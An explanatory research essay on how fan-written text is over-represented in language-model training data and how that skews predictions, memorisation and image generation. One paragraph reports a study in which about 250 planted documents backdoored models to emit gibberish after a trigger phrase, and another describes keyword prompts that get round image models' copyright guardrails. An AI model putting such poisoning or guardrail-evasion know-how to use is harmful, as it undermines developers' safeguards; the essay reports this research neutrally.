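The imbalance is much larger for individual franchises. Page counts from fan wikis measure it poorly, since a page may hold only a paragraph. Fanfiction allows a rough comparison by length.

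AO3 has 76,695 stories about Sherlock Holmes and John Watson as a couple. If their mean length is the same as in Wolska and colleagues' subsets, 7,900 to 10,500 tokens, they total 600 to 800 million tokens. The copy of Wikipedia that Chen and colleagues used has 10.1 billion tokens and covers every country and major disease, so the stories about this one fictional romance would equal 6 to 8 percent of its length.

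The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because those subsets aren't a random sample of AO3. Even half as much text would probably exceed what Wikipedia has on any single disease. It is hard to think of a baseline that would justify this difference, except perhaps the number of people who enjoy such stories. However, this compares an archive with an encyclopedia, and nobody has shown that any training corpus contains all of these stories.

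### Who writes the text

A subject can gain a lot of text without gaining many followers, because a few people write most of it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that a relatively small number of editors produced most of Wikipedia. Most of those editors are men, and few come from rural areas. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most, seven are US presidents and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

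Reddit's users also differ from the general population. Gururangan and colleagues cite figures for 2016 in which 71 percent of users were male and 59 percent were between 18 and 29. Fanfiction writers can be even younger, and FanFiction.net has many teenage users.

Reddit looks unrepresentative of people who play games, too. The Entertainment Software Association's *America Plays* reports that 53 percent of players are male and 46 percent are female. But men play for longer. If there are about as many men as women, the official time-use figures imply that men account for 69 percent of time spent on games, almost the same as their share of Reddit's users in 2016. Text from Reddit may therefore reflect heavy players fairly well but the average player badly. The comparison uses figures nine years apart, and people who post about games may differ from Reddit's users as a whole.

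Quality filters then favour some of these writers over others. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a classifier that separates random web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher. Each effect was small. For example, a doubling of local home values raised a school's average score by about one percentage point.

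Subject and form mattered more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about sports scored about 25 points higher than one about food, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. If the same pattern holds outside student newspapers, the filter would favour long stories and wiki articles over short forum posts.

Gururangan and colleagues also report that the filter scored fan fiction higher than Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays, but their "fan fiction" came from BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels, so the result is about amateur novels. It shows that the filter doesn't measure literary merit, but the filter could simply score prose higher than verse and dialogue.

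Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence about games in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites that had a page about their creators, extracted how individual creators described themselves, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. One filter, of a type used for the Pile, gives higher scores to text that resembles pages linked from Reddit. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, 43 percent of game developers' pages remained, the highest share for any role, followed by 39 percent of game designers' pages.

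Most of these people are presumably professionals, but they write about the same subjects as fans. Other hobbies did worse. A filter that gives higher scores to pages resembling Wikipedia's references placed 25 percent of quilters' pages and 24 percent of crafters' pages in the lowest-scoring tenth. Such filters can over-represent one hobby and under-represent another even if their followers write the same amount.

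### What chatbot users ask for

All four baselines measure a subject's importance outside chatbot use. A developer might reasonably measure it by what people want from the model instead, and by that measure fan text looks much less excessive.

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify whether the user wanted fiction, based on the start of each conversation. In a test on 300 conversations that all three researchers had labelled by hand, 97 percent of the conversations it marked as requests for fiction were marked correctly, and it found 94 percent of all the requests for fiction.

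Fiction came up in 34 percent of the conversations, and 49 percent of those involved fanfiction, or about 17 percent of all the conversations. The definition of fanfiction was broad enough to include asking what would happen if Arya, a character in *Game of Thrones*, were a lady. But the classifier missed about 15 percent of the fanfiction in the hand-labelled sample, so the true share could be higher.

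These requests can serve as another baseline. Creative writing made up 5.4 percent of the tokens that the DCLM classifier selected in Wettig and colleagues' sample. Dividing that share by the baseline of 34 percent gives a ratio of 0.16, so by this measure the corpus has far too little fiction.

But a few users account for most of that demand. Two percent of those who asked for fiction produced more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. The most prolific one started nearly the same story thousands of times, about a character from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* going into labour. When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34 to 7.1 percent, and the ratio rose to about 0.8, close to parity.

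Fan archives have a similar imbalance among their writers. Gupta and colleagues quote the AO3 scholars Aarthi Vadde and Richard So, who say of the site's power users that "it is their work that populates the site". Counting every conversation gives more weight to the heaviest users, just as counting every token gives more weight to the most prolific writers. Counting people better measures how widely an interest is shared, though a company that wants to serve its most active customers might prefer to count conversations.

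WildChat's users probably aren't typical either. They reached the chatbot through Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine learning models, where it was free and needed no account. That may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would not write under their own names. The share of fiction was also higher in WildChat than in an earlier study of conversations with Claude. Demand also depends partly on the training data, since people are more likely to keep asking for fanfiction if the model is good at it.

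Demand for fanfiction in general also doesn't justify the amount of text about any particular franchise. Harry Potter, *Star Wars* and Marvel are among the largest subjects on AO3. The leading subjects in WildChat were *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, the games *Freedom Planet* and *League of Legends*, and the manga *Naruto*. Heavy users account for much of that list. Counting only one conversation per user puts *Game of Thrones* and Pokémon at the top with *Naruto* and *Freedom Planet*. A corpus could therefore have about the right amount of fanfiction overall and still have far too much about one couple and very little about the characters users ask for.

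## Why can a small community decide the answer to some prompts?

A community that writes a tiny share of a corpus can still write most of the sentences that contain a particular word. A model learns what follows that word largely from those sentences, so when the word appears in a prompt, the model tends to use the community's meaning.

### Prediction as a guess about the source

Someone who finds half a sentence on a torn page will probably guess what kind of page it came from, and then guess the next word on that basis. One can describe a language model's prediction in the same way. Treat the corpus as a mixture of sources, such as encyclopedia articles, news stories and forum posts about one game, and write s for any one of them. Then

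P(next | prompt) = Σₛ P(next | s, prompt) × P(s | prompt)

P(next | s, prompt) is the probability of the next token if the text comes from source s. P(s | prompt) is the probability that the text comes from s, given the prompt so far. The prediction is an average over all sources, with more likely sources counting for more.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

P(s | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | s) × P(s)

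The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we calculate the right-hand side for every source and then scale the results to add up to 1. P(s) is the source's text share. P(prompt | s) is how often that source contains text like the prompt. For a one-word prompt, this is the word's density.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, apply this formula to two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, to explain why prompts can so easily push a model off course. A few sentences that resemble Reddit posts raise the weight on Reddit, and the model may then fall into what they call "Reddit mode". This can happen even if the user doesn't mention Reddit or intend the change.

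### A worked example

Suppose that fan text about a game makes up 1 percent of a corpus and uses a certain word once per thousand words. The word might be a rare English noun that is also the name of a weapon in the game. All other text uses it once per million words. If a prompt contains this word and no other useful clue, the weights are:

- game: 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001
- everything else: 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.00000099

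The probability that the word has the game's sense is 0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.00000099), or about 91 percent. Equivalently, in a corpus of 5 trillion words, the game's fans would use the word 50 million times and everyone else about 5 million times, so about ten of every eleven uses would refer to the weapon.

If the game's share of the corpus falls to 0.1 percent, the probability of the game's sense is still about 50 percent.

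Suppose the share is 1 percent again, but the prompt has a second word that is 50 times more likely in other text than in the game's. The odds in favour of the game were about 10 to 1. Dividing them by 50 gives about 1 to 5, a probability of 17 percent. The table shows two more cases.

| Game's text share | Word's density in game text, relative to other text | Second word in the prompt | Probability of the game's sense |
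|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 times | none | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | none | 50% |
| 1% | 1,000 times | 50 times likelier in other text | 17% |
| 10% | 2 times | none | 18% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 times | none | 91% |

Text about a game dominates a word that hardly anyone but its fans uses, even if that text is only 0.01% of the corpus, whereas a game with 10% of the corpus has little influence over a word that its fans use only twice as often as other people.

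The formula multiplies share by relative density, so a tenfold change in either has about the same effect when the share is small. Density matters more in practice because it varies much more. Switching from the DCLM classifier to FineWeb-Edu cuts the share of text about games by a factor of almost eight. A cut of that size would lower the probability in the first row from 91 to about 56 percent. But if the word were 100,000 times denser in the game's text, the same cut would only lower the probability from 99.9 to 99.2 percent.

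The probability of an output depends on how likely each source is and how often text from that source continues that way. If game text continues the word with "damage" 30 percent of the time and other text almost never does, the model would give "damage" a probability of about 27 percent in the first row, 15 percent in the second and 5 percent in the third. If the model does write "damage", that token becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, and acts as another source cue for games. A small initial lean toward game text can therefore grow over a few sentences.

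The arithmetic probably overstates the effect of adding more cues, because multiplying the cues' ratios assumes that words within a source occur independently, which they don't. For example, the word "Holmes" adds very little information after "Sherlock".

### How literally to take the formula

The formula idealises what a network does. Nobody gives the network a list of sources or programs it to apply Bayes' rule, and it isn't clear what should count as one source, since a game's fan text could be treated as one or fifty. We can still expect a network to follow the formula roughly, because training reduces the loss, and if text comes from a mixture of sources, no predictor that sees only the tokens has a lower expected loss than this weighted average.

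In an early test, described in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) generated artificial documents, each with a hidden concept that shaped all of its text. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type, were trained on these documents and learned to infer the concept shared by the examples in a prompt. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue more generally that a model trained on sequences from several distinct sources must learn to adapt to its context. They also checked this on artificial data.

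Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how close networks come to the ideal. They trained small transformers on sequences of symbols from artificial sources and compared the results with the exact Bayesian prediction. In one experiment, the sequences came in equal numbers from three families of sources, and nothing indicated which family a sequence came from. After four symbols, the loss of the two four-layer transformers was only 0.005 and 0.003 bits higher than that of the exact Bayesian prediction (the outcome of a fair coin toss is worth one bit).

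Networks did worse when the structure was harder to detect. In another experiment, each symbol stood for a pair of hidden values, and the code linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a predictor that ignored the pairs, but eight-layer transformers with more training came within 0.003 bits of the ideal.

Feder and Urbanke also tested sequences from outside the training families. For one such test, they calculated in advance that a Bayesian predictor limited to those families would keep losing 2.24 bits per symbol, however long the sequence. The transformer's loss was close to this, at 2.31 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols. If large language models behave similarly, they will tend to treat a word in an unfamiliar setting as if it came from the most similar kind of text in their training data.

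The evidence from natural text is less direct. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that telling a model where each page comes from helps it learn, mainly by grouping pages from the same source. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) describes a method for estimating the mix of sources in a model's training data from its output. For Meta's LLaMA, the method was 95 percent accurate, but its accuracy fell to 42 percent when it had to separate Common Crawl from C4, a filtered version that reads much the same. This suggests that the s in the formula should stand for kinds of text that differ noticeably. A fan forum that reads like any other forum offers few cues to its source apart from its special vocabulary.

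*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model settles on the single most probable interpretation instead of averaging. In that case, the 91 percent in the worked example would in effect become 100 percent and the 17 percent would become zero, so one added word could switch the answer completely.

### Common statements overshadow rare ones

Experiments with controlled frequencies show that when one statement is much more common than another with similar wording, a model can wrongly give an answer that fits the more common one. Asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. The words "North Korea" are so strongly associated with him that "singer" had too little effect. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named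 this kind of error knowledge overshadowing.

The same group then looked for a law that would predict it. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on sentences of random tokens, so that no earlier knowledge could interfere. Each sentence had some wording shared with others, a distinctive part, and an answer. For every sentence with the rarer answer, the training data had between 2 and 100 with the common one. The researchers measured how often a model gave the common answer when the distinctive part required the rare one, and divided this by how often it gave the common answer correctly.

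This error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio:

R = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

Here P is the number of common statements per rare one, and α and P₀ are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. Raising the ratio from 10:1 to 100:1 therefore adds as much error as raising it from 1:1 to 10:1. The error rate rose in the same way as the shared wording got longer relative to the distinctive part, and as the model grew from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

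Zhang and colleagues tested the law beyond random tokens by using it to predict how often existing models would make errors after further training on invented facts in English. In one set of these facts, the answer was Dubai for five events and Istanbul for one. The predicted error rates were off by an average of 8.0 percent of the actual rate. That accuracy is impressive for a law fitted to meaningless sentences, though the invented facts shared those sentences' simple structure.

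The ratio P compares only statements that share most of their wording. If one claim about a name appears a hundred times on a forum and a different claim appears once in the rest of the corpus, P is 100 regardless of the forum's share of the text.

But the mixture formula doesn't fully explain these errors. The distinctive part of each sentence fully determines the answer, so an ideal predictor that had seen the training data would hardly ever be wrong. The networks gave the distinctive part too little weight, especially when it was short. The 17 percent in the worked example may be too optimistic, because a real model might also underweight the second word, particularly in a long prompt full of words from the game.

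Zhang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered questions based on Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about a cat in a sealed box that may be alive or dead. In a short question about putting a dead cat in the box, the model correctly gave a 0 percent chance of finding it alive. When the prompt listed the full contents of the box, still including a dead cat, the model answered 50 percent, as in the usual version. This is a single case, and the researchers couldn't check how often the usual version appears in OpenAI's data. They could run this kind of check for OLMo-7B, whose training corpus is public. Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of the male version in the corpus and none of the female one. The researchers report only five queries of this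 kind.

More recent models still make similar mistakes. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 500 everyday questions in which a familiar association suggests the wrong action. One illustration is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances, but the car has to be there to be washed. Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors on 3.6 percent of the 500 questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 on 36.4 percent. The prompt always included the decisive fact, so context doesn't always override a familiar association. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to imbalances in pretraining data, but they couldn't measure the imbalances without access to the data.

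### Names that a famous and an obscure subject share

Names provide a more natural test, since many belong to several people or things. Abe Lincoln, for example, is the name of both a US president and a trombonist. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduced AmbER, a benchmark of 2,093 names shared by different people and 5,237 shared by other things, such as Apple the company, Apple the band and *The Apple*, a film from 1980. The researchers ranked the subjects behind each name by Wikipedia page views in October 2019 and generated about 80,000 queries, each with enough information to identify its subject. For example, "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" can only refer to the trombonist.

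The benchmark tests how well programs called retrievers find the right document for a question, not what a language model remembers. All four retrievers did better on the famous subjects. On questions about people, the most accurate retriever ranked a namesake's page above the right page 3.7 percent of the time when the question was about the most famous person with the name, and 28.7 percent of the time when it was about someone less famous. Across all the retrievers and tasks, this error was about two to ten times as common for the less famous subjects. The gap in accuracy also tended to widen as the gap in page views grew.

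One retriever, TF-IDF, scores documents by the words they share with the query, and it favoured the famous subjects too. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues suggest this is because famous subjects have longer Wikipedia pages, which use the relevant words more often. If so, the volume of text alone can cause confusion, even without a trained network. A fan wiki's long page on a minor character could have the same advantage over a short page on a real person with the same name.

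When the researchers gave a question-answering model the right document, the gap between famous and obscure subjects nearly closed or reversed, so the difficulty was almost entirely in finding the right subject. On questions about people, the model scored 77.7 for the famous and 83.0 for the obscure with the right document, compared with 33.8 and 22.3 with documents from a retriever.

Hu and colleagues found something similar in language models' own knowledge. They chose pairs of scientists with similar careers, wrote a description that fitted both, and added a fact that ruled one of them out. The models had to name the scientist described. The scientists in each pair had different names, so the test measures whether models can tell similar people apart, not whether they can handle shared names. On 2,925 questions, with only the two names to choose from, error rates ranged from 2.5 percent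 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini's rate may be low partly because it helped write the questions. When the prompt also included a profile of each scientist, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4 percent, and six of the eight configurations made no errors.

Missing knowledge explains only some of the errors. Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive facts in separate, simpler questions. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly in 61 percent of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist. It could state the facts but didn't use them when choosing between the two scientists. More reasoning reduced Claude's error rate from 23.9 to 6.2 percent but hardly helped GPT-5.2.

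Fame's role is less clear in these results than in AmbER. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61 percent of the questions, yet every model was wrong less often on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 in its high-effort setting, for example, was wrong on 8.2 percent of those questions and 13.5 percent of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that models favour particular associations, such as those between a person and a prize or university, over famous names in general.

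*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports the opposite for multiple-choice questions. The researchers changed only how popular each question's wrong options were, again measured by Wikipedia page views, and this caused large swings in accuracy. In one case, a small DeepSeek model chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, the less famous Marie de' Medici.

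Changing only the wrong options isolates popularity better than the test with scientists does. That test has a confounder, because models have learned more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. Both results are compatible with the mixture formula, in which a lot of text about a subject raises its initial weight but also helps the model learn which facts don't fit the subject.

How often a subject appears in training data may be a better measure of popularity here than page views. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often subjects appear in the training data of two open OLMo models and asks the models how popular those subjects are. The models' judgments followed the counts more closely than popularity on Wikipedia. The two measures usually agree, but where fans write far more about a character than the public reads,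 a model's popularity judgments should follow the fans' writing.

*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark on people in historical sources about the Mongol world, includes five pairs of different people with identical names. All five models got every pair wrong when given only the names, but made almost no mistakes when given evidence from the sources, such as dates and family relations. Five pairs are very few, and nobody could have told these people apart by name alone, but the result fits with the others in showing how much relevant context helps.

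None of these experiments used a word that has both an ordinary meaning and a fan-community meaning. They support the parts of the explanation separately: models default to frequent associations when the prompt is ambiguous, and supplying the right information usually corrects this.

### How a "video game plumber" becomes Mario

Generic words can also act as source cues when they occur together. The best evidence is from image models, which learn from pictures and their captions. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's plumber, Mario, although neither word is specific to him. Many captions mention plumbers or video games, but presumably nearly all the captions that mention both are about Mario.

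Luxi He and colleagues tested image models on 50 popular characters from films, animation and games. They used GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, to judge whether a picture showed the intended character, and it was right 82.5 percent of the time. The image model Playground v2.5 drew about 60 percent of the characters recognisably when the prompt named them, and about 48 percent when the prompt described them in about 60 words without the name.

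The researchers then asked which individual words have this effect. For each character, GPT-4 proposed candidate keywords, and the researchers ranked them by how often they appeared with the character's name in a training corpus. They compared four corpora: LAION, a large collection of image captions, and the text corpora C4, OpenWebText and the Pile. They also tried ranking keywords by how close their numerical representations in the image model were to that of the name, and having a language model choose the keywords.

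Keywords from LAION worked best in most comparisons. Prompts with five of them produced almost as many characters as a 60-word description, and prompts with twenty produced more. He and colleagues think this is because image models more commonly train on LAION than on the text corpora. This supports the idea that a model picks up associations from its own training data rather than from the web in general. It would be hard to explain why the choice of corpus made a difference if all that mattered was how obviously the words described a character.

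Attempts to prevent the effect provide more evidence. When the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite prompts to avoid copyrighted characters, Playground drew 14 of the 50 characters, down from about 30. The rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained an average of 0.67 LAION keywords, compared with 0.39 for those that didn't. When the researchers also gave Playground the character's name and ten associated keywords as a negative prompt (a list of things to avoid), it drew about 4 characters.

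This evidence is correlational with respect to training data, because He and colleagues didn't train a model on captions with the associations removed. It also isn't specifically about fans, since Mario is one of the best-known characters in the world and his captions also come from shops and news sites. But in fan text too, a combination of ordinary words can be a strong cue, even if each word is a weak one.

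Later image models behave similarly. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models in March 2026, including Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1, with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and logos. Prompts without the name produced a recognisable character, person or logo 27 to 28 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for prompts with the name. The models refused named prompts more often, and these figures count refusals as failures, so the difference understates the name's influence.

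The descriptions were also less generic than "videogame, plumber". The keywords for Wonder Woman included a golden lasso, a tiara and Amazonian armour, which would make most people think of her too. The software that judged the images looked for any recognisable character, person or logo, not only the intended one, and it was only moderately accurate, with an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Most of the researchers work for Sony, which owns film and game franchises and so has an interest in the result.

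The models produced recognisable images 1.7 times as often for the more mainstream subjects as for the less mainstream ones, as one would expect if more training images make an association stronger. But Hoag and colleagues warn that the judging software probably recognises famous characters more easily too, which would exaggerate the difference. They also used a language model to list the less mainstream subjects, so even those were well known enough for it to name, and the list wouldn't have included a character known only to readers of one small wiki.

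## How much text does a model need before it knows a fictional world?

There is no fixed amount, because what a model learns about a subject depends on how often each fact recurs, how large the model is and how much other text competes for its capacity. The text of a few famous books recurs so often in training data that some models can reproduce nearly all of it. It is hard to tell how much of that comes from complete copies and how much from people quoting the books.

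### Facts that appear in few documents

In the classic measurement, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The researchers ran software over 2.1 terabytes of text, including C4 and the Pile, to find the people, places and things that each document names.

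BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. These counts overstate how often the facts appear, because in a manual check of 300 relevant documents, only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question. At that rate, about three in ten relevant documents give the answer.

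People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so questions about rare facts are probably not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4 twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but only a little on questions with few, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly either. This makes it likely that the first model learned its correct answers from the relevant documents.

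Counting documents that mention only the subject predicted accuracy less well, and not at all when the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. On a fan wiki, a heroine's name may be on thousands of pages and her childhood pet's name on only one, so the wiki's total size is a poor guide to whether a model will know the pet.

Models have grown and improved a great deal since BLOOM. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey by Google researchers, describes persistent failures on infrequent and specialised knowledge, even though average performance has risen with scale.

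### A threshold for learning

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rises gradually with the number of documents. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that a model can also jump from learning almost none of the facts in a source to learning most of them.

The researchers invented large numbers of people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. A model could learn these facts only from the invented biographies, each about 100 tokens long and worded differently from one repetition to the next. The researchers mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested a model by giving it a prompt such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and checking whether it continued with exactly the right city.

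In one experiment, models with 70 million parameters trained on text that included 320,000 biographies. When biographies made up 10, 15 or 20 percent of the text, the models did no better than random guessing, which would have given an accuracy of 0.44 percent. Accuracy was 0.8 percent at a share of 25 percent, 7.3 percent at 30, 40.4 percent at 40 and 58.1 percent at 45. The share at which accuracy begins to rise sharply is the critical mixing ratio. There is also a critical model size. With the share held constant, models below this size learned almost none of the biographies, and models somewhat above it learned most of them. The critical size was larger when the share was smaller.

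Training for longer hardly helped below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model whose training data was 20 percent biographies still scored close to zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the limited capacity of a model. A well-trained model uses its capacity for whatever lowers its average loss most. Learning a fact that appears once per million tokens lowers that loss ten times as much as learning an equally surprising fact that appears once per ten million. General web text competes for the same capacity, although labelling text by source can protect knowledge from some of this competition, as a later section explains. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so it gains less from learning more of them. At some size, that gain falls below the gain from learning a biography. Since all the biographies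 appear equally often, nearly all of them become worth learning at about the same model size.

The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with model size M as C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. The gain from a little more capacity is then proportional to M^(−α−1), and a model learns a fact only if the fact's frequency is above a threshold:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ M^(α+1)

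The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. Gu and colleagues found a similar trend in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 model families, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data.

### The same amount of text about fewer people

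Another experiment shows why a model may learn one source almost completely and hardly learn another of the same size. The researchers trained models with 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, of which 6.4 billion were always biographies. They started with 1.28 million people, then left some out at random and repeated the others more often to keep the amount of biography text the same.

| People included | Tokens of text per person | Accuracy over all 1.28 million people | Approximate accuracy for the people included |
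|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 5,000 | 0.42% | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 8,000 | 1.22% | 2% |
| 720,000 | 8,900 | 39.81% | 71% |
| 640,000 | 10,000 | 37.46% | 75% |
| 320,000 | 20,000 | 23.53% | 94% |

The last column gives a rough accuracy for the people the model had read about, calculated by dividing each published accuracy by those people's share of the total. This is needed because the published accuracies appear to be averages over everyone, including people the model hadn't read about.

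Cutting the number of people from 800,000 to 720,000 gave each person only 11 percent more text, but it raised accuracy for those people from about 2 percent to about 71 percent. Discarding 44 percent of the biographies produced a model that stored about as many facts as 510,000 biographies contain, while the model trained on the full set stored almost none.

A fact's share of the text mattered more than how often it was repeated. When Gu and colleagues trained a model on all 1.28 million biographies for four times as long, it went through each one about 200 times and still scored near zero. The model trained on 640,000 biographies had gone through each one only about 100 times.

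If fan text works the same way, two communities that write the same amount could have very different effects on a model. Thousands of stories about one couple repeat a small set of facts, and a model might learn nearly all of those facts. It might learn very little about any one object from a wiki of the same length with a page for each of 100,000 minor objects.

The form of the text could also matter. In an experiment with real Wikipedia biographies, the researchers added one-line summaries of each person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text constant. When the summaries were 10 percent as long as the original biographies, the model learned about four times as many facts. At 30 percent, it learned about 20 times as many. The fact boxes on wiki pages and the headers of fanfiction stories are similarly compact, so a model may learn more per token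 from them than from the prose below them.

No franchise makes up close to 20 percent of a real corpus, so the thresholds in these experiments don't carry over. Large models also have much lower thresholds than these small ones. Real sources mix common facts with rare ones, so Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible for a whole source than for a single fact. A model will therefore probably know only part of a franchise, with the main characters well above the threshold and most of the *Star Wars* furniture below it.

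A 2025 result seems to conflict with all this. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. That number was enough for both a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion, which was trained on more than 20 times as much text. But the planted documents all taught one simple response to a phrase that appeared nowhere else, so no other text competed with them. The closest fan equivalent to that phrase is a nickname that only one forum uses. Fan text contains thousands of separate facts, mostly in words that other people also use, and fanfiction often contradicts its source on purpose.

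### Which novels GPT-4 recognised

*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tested which works of fiction OpenAI's models knew. The researchers took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, hid the name and had the model fill it in. In a passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, for example, the narrator curses someone for not giving her a biography of the man she is about to interview. GPT-4 correctly answered "Kate". One of the researchers tried the test using only the passages and got every answer wrong. Always guessing "Mary", the most common name, would have scored 0.6 percent.

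The test used 100 passages from each of 571 works published between 1749 and 2020. GPT-4 scored 98 percent on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76 percent on the first Harry Potter book, 72 percent on *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, 57 percent on *1984* and 51 percent on *The Fellowship of the Ring*.

Most books scored far lower. Novels from before 1923, which are out of copyright, averaged 24.4 percent, and science fiction and fantasy averaged 23.5 percent. Horror came next, at 5.4 percent. Bestsellers averaged 3.3 percent, romance 2.9 percent, Pulitzer Prize nominees 2.6 percent and novels by Black authors 1.7 percent. Twelve of the 20 highest-scoring books published after 1928 were science fiction or fantasy.

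Those genres have large fan communities, but fans may not be the reason for the high scores. The 12 books include *1984* and *Fahrenheit 451*, which many people read at school. Romance also has devoted readers who write a great deal online, yet GPT-4 hardly recognised romance books.

Chang and colleagues then searched the web for exact ten-word strings from randomly chosen passages. Google returned an average of 3,074 results for the first Harry Potter book, 92 for *The Hunger Games* and 41 for *A Game of Thrones*. A book's number of results predicted GPT-4's recognition score well for books from before 1928 (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings) but only loosely for later ones (0.37).

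Copyrighted passages turned up most often on the Internet Archive (337 hits), the paper-sharing site Academia.edu (257) and Goodreads (234), where readers post reviews and favourite quotations. Three study sites, Course Hero, Quizlet and LitCharts, had 526 hits between them. No fan wiki or fanfiction archive was in the top ten. If this sample is typical, students and teachers put more of these books' wording online than fan communities do.

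A model can pass the missing-name test without having memorised the passage. If it recognises the book from its style or situation, it could guess the main character and often be right, which probably helps with books where one character dominates. When GPT-4 gave a wrong name, the name was more likely to come from a book it knew well than from one it didn't, so famous characters appeared in its answers about other books.

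*OWL* (2025) used the same kind of test and found a similar gap. Models did well on famous titles such as *Of Mice and Men* but scored near zero on some less prominent works.

### How much of a book models can reproduce

Reproducing a book's exact wording is a stricter test. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open models this way on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters forward and repeated this until the end of the book.

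They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87 percent on average. A book's coverage is the fraction of its text that lies in at least one extractable passage.

Coverage of the first Harry Potter book was about 96 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had the model generate a near-exact copy of the whole book from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". Coverage was 49 percent for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, 12.5 percent for Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and below 2 percent for most of the 200 books.

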